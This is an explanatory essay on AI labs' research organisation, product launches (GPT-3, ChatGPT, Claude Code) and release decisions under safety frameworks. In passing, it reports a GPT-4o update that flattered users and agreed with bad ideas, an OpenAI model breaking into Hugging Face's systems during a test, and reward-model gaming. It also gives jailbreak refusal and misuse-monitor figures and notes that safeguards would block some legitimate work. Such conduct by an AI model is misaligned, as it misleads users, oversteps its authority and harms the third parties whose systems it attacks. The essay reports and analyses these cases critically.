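Microsoft Research has long been a separate corporate lab. After ChatGPT appeared, some of its researchers decided that its usual way of working was too slow. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) explains that one person with a clever idea could no longer compete with large teams elsewhere. That person's result would probably arrive late, and they couldn't build good enough models for comparison to convince anyone that the idea worked.

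John Langford and several colleagues therefore set up AI Frontiers within Microsoft Research in 2023. The group had about 50 people and chose a few joint projects. Neither managers nor individual researchers decided everything. Much of the group worked on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software. The group produced AutoGen, a framework for getting several agents to work together, and Fara, a model that operates a computer. Langford's colleagues in New York worked on more basic questions, such as better training methods and changes to the transformer.

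The group also shared its code with the rest of Microsoft Research, including a tested system for training small models. Langford knew of at least four separate attempts at Microsoft to build such a system, which suggests a lot of duplicated work. Compute was often very scarce.

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders had come from the startup Inflection in an earlier licence-and-hire deal. Langford accepts that the move made some sense, since each group was ahead of the other in places. But he found that the division's leaders cared about scaling (training bigger models on more data) and were "aggressively not" interested in research. He couldn't get them to use his group's ideas or even consider them seriously. He left, and says all the other founding leaders of AI Frontiers reached a similar conclusion.

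Langford thinks managers prefer scaling because its returns are much easier to predict. Suppose a manager can spend $100 million either on a bigger model that will reliably bring in $120 million or on ten $10 million research projects, each with a 10% chance of bringing in $150 million. The research is worth $150 million on average, but there is about a 35% chance that all ten projects will fail (0.9¹⁰). A manager facing a yearly review could sensibly choose scaling even though the company would do better with research.

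Scaling also makes research more valuable. A method that halves the cost of training saves $50 million on a $100 million model and $5 billion on a $10 billion one. Langford points to experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggesting that a variant of one of his group's designs might match a model twice its size. That would be very valuable if it held for the largest models. But the benefit might shrink at that size, so managers had some reason to want more evidence before changing an expensive training run.

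Langford gives one side's account, and he wrote it after losing the argument and resigning. Microsoft's managers may have rejected particular ideas on their merits, or wanted to end the duplication he himself describes. When Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, he said he wanted it to be the best place to do AI research. That doesn't fit well with Langford's description, although a recruiting promise is weak evidence of how managers later treated a particular group.

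Langford considered returning to Microsoft Research but decided against it. He thought that if his ideas couldn't reach a product from inside Microsoft AI, they had even less chance from a separate lab. He also thought Microsoft Research had broken an unwritten agreement that researchers who did good work could expect to continue it. A company that moves a successful group may find it harder to persuade the next group that success will protect it.

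### Meta from FAIR to Muse

Meta's lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), was more open than most. Besides papers, it produced PyTorch, software that many AI researchers now use to build and train models. For years a separate engineering group adapted machine learning for Meta's products, so FAIR was fairly free to choose its research questions.

Meta began to change this in 2023. FAIR released the first Llama language model to researchers that February, and within days Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, which took over the later Llama models from FAIR. The finding had reached a product team quickly, but some of the researchers behind it soon left, including two who co-founded Mistral. In January 2024 Zuckerberg brought FAIR and the product group closer together.

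Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which brought FAIR, the model builders and product teams into one organisation. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs there, some of them at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models.

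Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and then started AMI Labs. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta spent more and more on them. As with Tworek at OpenAI, this was partly a scientific disagreement, and Meta might have chosen language models even without a product to sell. But a lab like the early FAIR could have pursued both approaches more easily than an organisation under pressure to catch up.

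The new lab launched its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta kept the model's weights private, unlike Llama's. Zuckerberg had argued for open weights on the grounds that Meta didn't sell access to its models. That argument gets weaker as a company spends more on its models and expects them to earn money.

Meta also set up a 6,500-person unit called Applied AI to support this work. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that Meta had drafted highly skilled engineers into it to label training data. Some employees called the unit "the gulag", one interrupted a company-wide livestream to insult an executive, and Meta's chief technology officer described the reorganisation as "atrocious". These complaints may not represent all 6,500 people, but they fit Langford's observation that when a company relies on scaling alone, most of the work becomes collecting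 and refining data. Meta may well get better data this way, since few outside contractors can judge difficult code, but it is also giving some of its most employable staff a good reason to leave.

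## Turning an experiment into a new product: GPT-3, ChatGPT and Claude Code

Google's Search and Translate teams were waiting for a better language model, but in early 2020 OpenAI had no such teams. Its general model, GPT-3, could write an advertisement, summarise a contract or fix a short program, but OpenAI had no good way of knowing which of these uses people would pay for. It began by selling access to the model and watching what customers built. Two years later it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, as an experiment. Anthropic had its greatest success with Claude Code, a tool that its own engineers were already using.

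### Selling access to GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence alone, and the model would usually translate it. OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model for each new use, so one model could in principle support thousands of different products.

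In June OpenAI started offering access to its models through an API, which let a customer's program send text to OpenAI's machines and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access rather than publishing the weights. The income would help pay for research, the models were too expensive for most small companies to run themselves, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused them.

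Companies had to apply, and OpenAI let some of them into a private trial, which was free for the first two months, according to VentureBeat. They could then experiment with prompts, but before an application went live, OpenAI asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. This review was mainly a safety measure, but it also gave OpenAI a description of the products customers planned to launch.

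OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications for access to GPT-3 by September, when it licensed the model to Microsoft. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 working apps the following March, including search tools, summaries of customer feedback and characters for interactive stories. GPT-3 produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day for them, or about 15 million per app, though a few popular ones probably accounted for most of the total. The figures are good evidence of curiosity, but they don't measure how many of these products lasted.

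Watching customers also has a drawback, because a lab sees only the uses it permits. OpenAI considered open-ended applications especially easy to misuse, so a general chatbot was probably among the hardest things to get approved. In 2021 it cut off Project December, the game designer Jason Rohrer's service for designing chatbots, after Rohrer refused its restrictions. An open-ended chatbot turned out to be the most popular use of the technology, but OpenAI's rules had discouraged its customers from discovering this.

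### From human feedback to InstructGPT

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers prompted it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old, as if it were completing a list.

The method that fixed this came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems towards goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a good backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 of these judgements, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers had no customer in mind, and OpenAI had no product at the time. OpenAI's researchers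 later tried the method on written text in 2019 and on summaries in 2020.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. First, the model learned to imitate good answers to around 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had written themselves. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. From these rankings a separate model, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted which one people would choose:

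**chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 more prompts to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. They subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from the version trained on good answers. Without this penalty, a model can learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but no person would want.

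Contractors tested the result by comparing answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

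People can prefer an answer that is false. InstructGPT still invented information in 21% of answers that were supposed to rely only on a supplied text, about half GPT-3's rate. OpenAI had chosen and instructed the contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, which makes it less likely that the model had simply learned the tastes of a few people.

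Most of the prompts for the ranking, and all of those for the reinforcement learning, came from people using the API. OpenAI made InstructGPT the API's default in January 2022. The API, the company's first product, had therefore supplied prompts for improving the model and a way to bring a method from safety research to paying customers.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI built its chatbot from a newer model in its GPT-3.5 series. Contractors wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The researchers mixed these with the InstructGPT data and repeated the same kind of training.

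OpenAI's staff did not expect much of ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told *Forbes* in early 2023 that nobody there had been especially taken with the chatbot or thought it really useful. The company had considered shelving it in favour of more specialised tools, but those failed to catch on internally. Hao and Warzel (2023) report in *The Atlantic* article *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that a rumour about a chatbot from Anthropic helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

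OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, which it presented as an experiment. It had a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated from web traffic that 100 million people used it in January 2023.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* that he had expected it to gain a following, but nothing like the one it got. He also said that it scored about the same on standard tests as models that developers had been able to use for months. OpenAI had added training on dialogue and a web page where anyone could type a question without applying, paying or writing a program. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, but together they contributed far more to ChatGPT's popularity than any improvement in the underlying model.

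Calling the launch a preview reduced the harm that mistakes could do to OpenAI. On the day ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI listed its faults, including plausible but false answers, and asked users to report others. It had promised customers nothing and could have withdrawn ChatGPT. Google had shown its chatbot LaMDA only to small groups, partly because errors could damage its reputation for accuracy. OpenAI still had to pay to run the preview. Altman said in December 2022 that each chat probably cost a few cents. At five cents each, a million chats a day would cost $50,000. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription the following February.

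### Products that labs launched and dropped

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put online a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Like ChatGPT, Galactica wrote fluent text that was sometimes false. Scientists quickly published examples, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Meta had offered Galactica to experts for work in which this fault was least acceptable. Two launches can't prove that presentation decided the outcome, especially since ChatGPT was also better at following instructions.

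OpenAI has dropped several products too. In January 2023 it released a classifier meant to identify text written by AI. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if a teacher checked 100 essays and 20 were by AI, the tool would flag about five of those 20 and seven of the 80 written by students, so most of the students whose essays were flagged would be innocent. OpenAI said at launch that the tool was unreliable and that the company wanted feedback, then withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy.

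OpenAI launched plugins with well-known partners in March 2023, letting ChatGPT use services such as travel booking and grocery delivery. It closed them about a year later in favour of customised versions of ChatGPT, then tried a similar idea in October 2025 with apps inside the chatbot. Sora, its video app, lasted about seven months before OpenAI moved the chips it ran on to other work.

In a 2024 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on models and hardly bothered with products. He noted that ChatGPT took six months to get an iPhone app and eight to get an Android one. He said Google and Microsoft had made the opposite mistake by putting AI into everything without asking which products would benefit. He thought developers had come to believe they no longer needed to find out what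 people wanted, because language models were so general.

OpenAI's delay in releasing phone apps is weak evidence that it lost much, since ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users without one. Narayanan's wider criticism fits the period better. Plugins, for example, were better at showing what a model could connect to than at solving users' problems. He also thought that both labs were already turning into something like ordinary product companies, and the next two years largely supported that view.

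### Claude Code

Boris Cherny, an engineer, joined an experimental team at Anthropic called Labs in September 2024. Nobody had asked for a coding product, according to Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. Cherny believed there was a "product overhang", meaning that models could already do much more than the available tools allowed. *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), a report of his talk by the startup campus Station F, says that his prototype took less than a month. It ran in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands.

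*How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) describes an early version that could tell Cherny what music his computer was playing. It became much more useful once he let it read files and run commands. A chatbot could suggest a correction for a programmer to paste in, but this tool could search a project for the faulty file, change it, run the tests and try again if they failed. Sid Bidasaria joined as the second engineer, and Cat Wu became the product manager.

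Accounts of Claude Code's first days differ a little. Station F reports that Cherny's immediate colleagues were using the tool the day after he shared it. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of a podcast interview, says that his first internal post about it got two likes. Both may be true, since his immediate colleagues could have adopted a tool that others ignored. When Anthropic made it available to all its engineers that November, about 20% used it on the first day and half by the fifth, according to Orosz. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) quotes Cherny recalling that Dario Amodei asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

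Anthropic learned from internal use that skilled programmers would choose Claude Code over the tools they had, and it found faults quickly. Wu told the newsletter Every that the team's feedback channel got a message every five minutes. Anthropic still debated whether to release the tool. A tool that makes a lab's engineers faster gives the lab an advantage over its rivals, and the lab loses that advantage by selling it.

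Staff are unusual customers because they know how the model behaves, can ask its makers for help and don't pay for it. In the 1980s, Symbolics also started by selling a machine its staff had built for themselves, and found too few buyers outside AI research. Anthropic's engineers resembled a much larger group, the millions of people who write software for a living. Cherny had expected to sell the tool to large companies through their managers, but according to Station F, individual programmers tried it first, often at weekends, and then brought it to work.

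Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. When Anthropic bought Bun, whose software Claude Code used, it announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November. Run-rate revenue is current monthly revenue multiplied by 12, so Claude Code was bringing in about $83 million a month (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*). According to Anthropic, Claude Code's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion by February 2026, with more than half coming from businesses. That was about 18% of the company's $14 billion total.

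These figures come from announcements of an acquisition and a fundraising round, when Anthropic had a strong incentive to choose the most flattering measure. Calculating a run-rate also means assuming that customers who paid this month will keep paying. One subscription can cover both the chatbot and Claude Code, so any figure for Claude Code alone depends partly on how Anthropic divides the payment. The success was probably still real, because these errors would have to be very large to account for $2.5 billion a year.

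It is harder to say how much of the success came from the tool and how much from the model inside it. Growth was slow until Anthropic launched better models in May 2025, according to the podcast summary. Cherny no longer sees much difference between the tool and the model. Without the tool, programmers had to copy and paste even when the model was good, and with a weaker model the tool would probably have failed more often than they would tolerate.

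### Labs and other internal incubators

Anthropic's Labs team began in mid-2024 with two members, according to *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (Field, 2026). Anthropic expanded the team in January 2026. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, stepped down as Anthropic's chief product officer to lead it with Ben Mann, reporting to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. A separate product organisation is responsible for products that must work reliably for millions of users.

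Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* describes the process in general terms. The team experiments with things that Claude can only just do, gives unpolished versions to early users and passes on whatever succeeds. Anthropic credits this approach with Claude Code, the Model Context Protocol (a free standard for connecting AI systems to other software), and Cowork, which does office tasks such as reading files and filling in spreadsheets. But the document gives no time limit for an experiment, no minimum number of users and no test for ending one. It also lists no failures, which any team that tries uncertain ideas will have, so readers can't tell how often the method works.

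The same announcement says Claude Code went from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months. In its earlier announcement, Anthropic counted those six months from general availability in May 2025. It took nine months from the research preview in February.

Cowork appeared as a preview in January 2026, and people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage, according to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But office users who don't write code spent less than $75 a month each on average under Anthropic's business plan. In September Anthropic started merging Cowork with its main chatbot. An incubator would rate Cowork above Claude Code if it counted only users, but might not if it counted revenue per user.

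Cherny compares Labs, Anthropic's experimental division, to Bell Labs, according to Bloomberg. Labs may have similar freedom, but it looks for uses for models that another part of Anthropic has already built, whereas Bell's physicists were trying to understand semiconductors. Its work is closer to SRI's search for a market for CALO, except that Labs can ask its colleagues to change the models.

Google ran a more formal incubator, Area 120, from 2016. Employees applied with an idea, and those who were accepted could work on it full time. Successful projects moved into other parts of Google or became separate companies. In September 2022 Google cancelled seven of the incubator's 14 projects, and it closed most of the rest during job cuts in January 2023. A project could therefore fail because the parent company needed to save money. Another unit, Google Labs, later developed NotebookLM, which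 answers questions about documents that users upload. Google first showed it in May 2023 and stopped calling it experimental in October 2024, so the team had well over a year to show that it was useful.

OpenAI set up a small group called OAI Labs in September 2025 under Joanne Jang, who had led its work on how models should behave. Its job was to invent ways for people to work with AI beyond the chat window. Like Anthropic, OpenAI announced no deadline and no definition of failure. A fixed rule for ending projects could stop a slow one like NotebookLM too early, but without such a rule a well-liked project can keep using staff and chips for years.

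### How use changes the next research agenda

The use of a product can influence research through the data it produces, the failures it reveals and the money it brings in. All three influenced InstructGPT to some extent. OpenAI used customers' prompts as training material, tried to fix the problems they had with GPT-3, and had a commercial reason to do so.

The researchers also learned from the prompts that they had misjudged what mattered to customers. Academic tests of language models focused on tasks that a computer can easily mark, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that these tasks made up only about 18% of what API customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A lab that relied on the standard tests would have concentrated on a fairly small part of the demand.

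Safety researchers also learned from deployment. When OpenAI launched the API, it worried most about political disinformation. Brundage, Mayer and colleagues (2022) reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that the misuse OpenAI detected included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. Cherny's general argument for deployment is that some reliability and safety problems don't appear under laboratory conditions. This is a strong reason to use deployment to find faults in an existing system, but it doesn't show that selling a product helps anyone discover a better kind of system.

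But users reward what they like now, which may not be good for them or for the research. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. It explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another signal that had kept flattery under control. A few expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from trials with a small share of users.

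Each lab also learns mostly from its existing customers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, and contrasted this with an earlier estimate of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the ChatGPT figure includes personal use, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two companies' users would ask for different improvements.

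Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, thinks Anthropic's success with programmers may be misleading. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may want more of it. But an insurance company that processes claims faster may have the same number of claims and need less work done. If so, a lab that fits its models and forecasts to programmers could be disappointed in other markets, and the low spending by Cowork's office users is a small sign of this.

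Money probably influences the research agenda more than any rating does. According to Lorica, models that Anthropic had released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Customers leave old models quickly, so Anthropic has a good reason to keep funding research, but also to favour research that can improve the next model within months. A three-year project would need funding through several generations of models before it earned anything.

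Claude Code is some evidence against letting customers set the agenda, since none of them had asked for it. Cherny had time to experiment because Labs didn't have to respond to requests, and use by colleagues and customers improved the result only later. But he was looking for a new use for a model Anthropic had already trained, and he could test it within weeks. Incubators like Labs do little to help a researcher who wants to replace the model and will have nothing for users to try for years.

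## Deciding whether a finished system is released, limited or withheld

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own machines. But no lab can undo a cyberattack carried out with a model's help, or recall weights that people have downloaded. Labs therefore try to settle the most serious questions before outsiders use a system.

### From the first tests to the launch

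A lab starts by finding out what harm a determined person could do with the model. OpenAI's most worrying results for Astra, a model it developed in 2026, concerned cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI wrote a second test using 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

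The lab then tests whether its safeguards keep users from accessing these abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore adds separate programs that watch for misuse. If they caught nine-tenths of the requests the model let through, the attacker's chance over ten tries would fall to about 8%. The real chance could be higher, because a trick that fools the model may also fool the monitor, or lower, because OpenAI can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

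At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists report the results of these tests and the chief executive has the main say. Labs publish far less about how they make the other judgements.

A model that passes its safety tests may still cost too much to run. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged API customers 30 times as much as for GPT-4o for the same amount of input. The company was short of chips, so it started with its highest-paying subscribers, and it withdrew the model from the API that July. Safety measures add to the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new internal monitoring needs extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored. Product and finance managers presumably use demand forecasts to judge whether a model costs too much to run, and the chief executive can overrule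 them.

Lawyers check the system against privacy, copyright and AI law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that matches its safety practices to Californian and European rules. Executives can accept a legal risk that their lawyers warn about, but a regulator can overrule them. In June 2023 Google had to postpone the European Union launch of its chatbot, Bard, because Ireland's data-protection authority wanted more information about privacy. Bard launched in the EU a month later.

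A product team also judges whether the system works well enough for ordinary users, mostly by testing it with staff and a small share of customers. Good test results can outweigh a vaguer warning, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI said afterwards that concerns about a model's behaviour could block its launch even if users seemed to like the model.

Labs often choose something between a full launch and a refusal. They can limit a system to certain people, countries or features. OpenAI delayed Astra, then planned a general release in which only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

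### How the three labs' rules differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written rules for models that could cause a catastrophe. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
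| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Main evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any much more capable new model | A report on capabilities and, for the most capable models, one on safeguards | Early-warning tests, an estimate of the remaining risk and, at the highest levels, a safety case |
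| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions | The board can reverse a decision | Not stated |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, and the chief executive approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board and to the trust that chooses most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also ask for an outside review. Anthropic must get one if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

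OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders choose the group's members for one-year terms, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board's safety committee can demand information, and the board can order a different course.

Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for its highest-risk models. But it doesn't say who judges that argument, beyond mentioning legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that framework, calls this section thin and notes that there is little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticises OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

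OpenAI's rules have the clearest chain of authority, while Anthropic's give the most power to people with no financial stake in the company. At both companies, however, the person with the most influence over release decisions is also responsible for revenue.

All three labs may also take rivals into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than that rival. Google may count the weak safeguards on a rival's model as a reason its own release adds little risk, and it doesn't require its own safeguards to be stronger than the rival's. Even if each release adds little risk on its own, this reasoning can let standards fall across the industry.

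### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had no framework for deciding whether to release a model when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It feared that people would use the larger model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. OpenAI released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November.

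Outside researchers tested the risks between these stages. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, respondents rated text from the largest model only slightly more credible than text from the next largest, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had no product, so the delay cost it very little in sales, and the warnings brought it a great deal of publicity. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger and said they couldn't check its claims without the model. In August two recent Brown University graduates published their own version and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing power. OpenAI's restriction could therefore delay a capable imitator by only about six months.

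I think the staged release of GPT-2 was a reasonable experiment, since OpenAI learned something at each stage and gave up almost nothing. It is much weaker as evidence that holding back a model prevents harm, because GPT-2 may not have been dangerous enough for the delay to matter.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began wider deployment in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

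Anthropic probably gave up far more by delaying its chatbot than OpenAI did by delaying the full release of GPT-2. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the company most people associated with chatbots. But Anthropic was a small startup with limited compute, and nobody can know how many of ChatGPT's users it could have attracted or served.

Keeping Claude private may also have slowed the AI race less than Anthropic had hoped, because a rumour about the unreleased chatbot helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT. Outsiders have mostly Anthropic's own flattering account of its motives. Still, the company had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT and didn't sell it, which is stronger evidence of restraint than a written promise.

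### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large technology and finance organisations, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

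Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time, but by June it had reduced that loss with Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Selling both a restricted and a public version of the same model lets a lab earn money from most of the model's abilities while keeping the most dangerous ones from most users, but only if the public version's safeguards work.

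Critics objected that a private company was choosing who could defend themselves first. The first group included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which had invested in Anthropic, while many smaller companies and foreign governments had to wait. Some security researchers also thought Anthropic had overstated how unusual the model was. AISLE, a security startup, reported that small open models could recognise several of the same flaws when it showed them the relevant code. Recognising a flaw this way is much easier than finding it in a program with millions of lines, so the test is only partial evidence against Anthropic's claim.

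The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos, because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The company could presumably also have lifted the restriction without breaking the policy.

### Commercial pressure on the decision

Arrow's theory of research explains why companies may invest too little in work that mostly benefits others, and a lab deciding whether to delay a release for safety work can face a similar problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and another month of safety work would halve that chance. Waiting reduces the expected damage by $1 billion. If the delay costs the lab $300 million in sales, society probably still gains from it. But if the lab would pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, waiting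 saves it an expected $100 million, so it makes more money by launching now.

Withholding a system is certain to lose sales within weeks, while the disaster it might prevent probably won't happen at all. A well-meaning executive can therefore keep deciding that the evidence is good enough for release, even though the lab's staff may refuse to reason this way and reputation can make a disaster more expensive for the company.

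Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged the current models to be low-risk. These two views are consistent, because a person can approve today's model without endorsing the race to build its successors.

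David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). The *Financial Times* separately reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that tests for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

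On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cited its decision in February to drop its commitment to pause even if rivals did not. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

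These complaints deserve attention because Coxon and Robinson gave up well-paid jobs, and Robinson had worked directly on the documents that justify releases. But two resignations can't show how a company makes most of its decisions, and a long list of signatures mainly measures how widely people share a concern. The changes to the companies' own rules are easier to check.

OpenAI once promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its 2025 framework dropped the "medium" category and allows the release of a "High" capability model once its safeguards are good enough. This is arguably more sensible, because a dangerous ability with strong protection may do less harm than a weaker one with none. But the change also replaced a fairly simple limit with a judgement about safeguards, which commercial pressure can influence more easily.

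OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" capability until it has specified safeguards for that level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 7 August 2026 it decided that its Astra model might have done so. It had already begun pausing work after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

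Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI had therefore approved its first Critical model before it finished writing the standard. The company did pause, which it described as expensive, so the framework probably affected its actions. But nobody outside OpenAI could compare the decision with a rule written in advance.

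### Whether a lab should pause alone

Anthropic's February change went further because it altered when the company promises to stop. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only with the required safeguards, whatever other companies did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

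Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It still promises to delay in two situations involving models able to automate AI research: when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and when all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In April it clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026), though this doesn't commit it to pausing.

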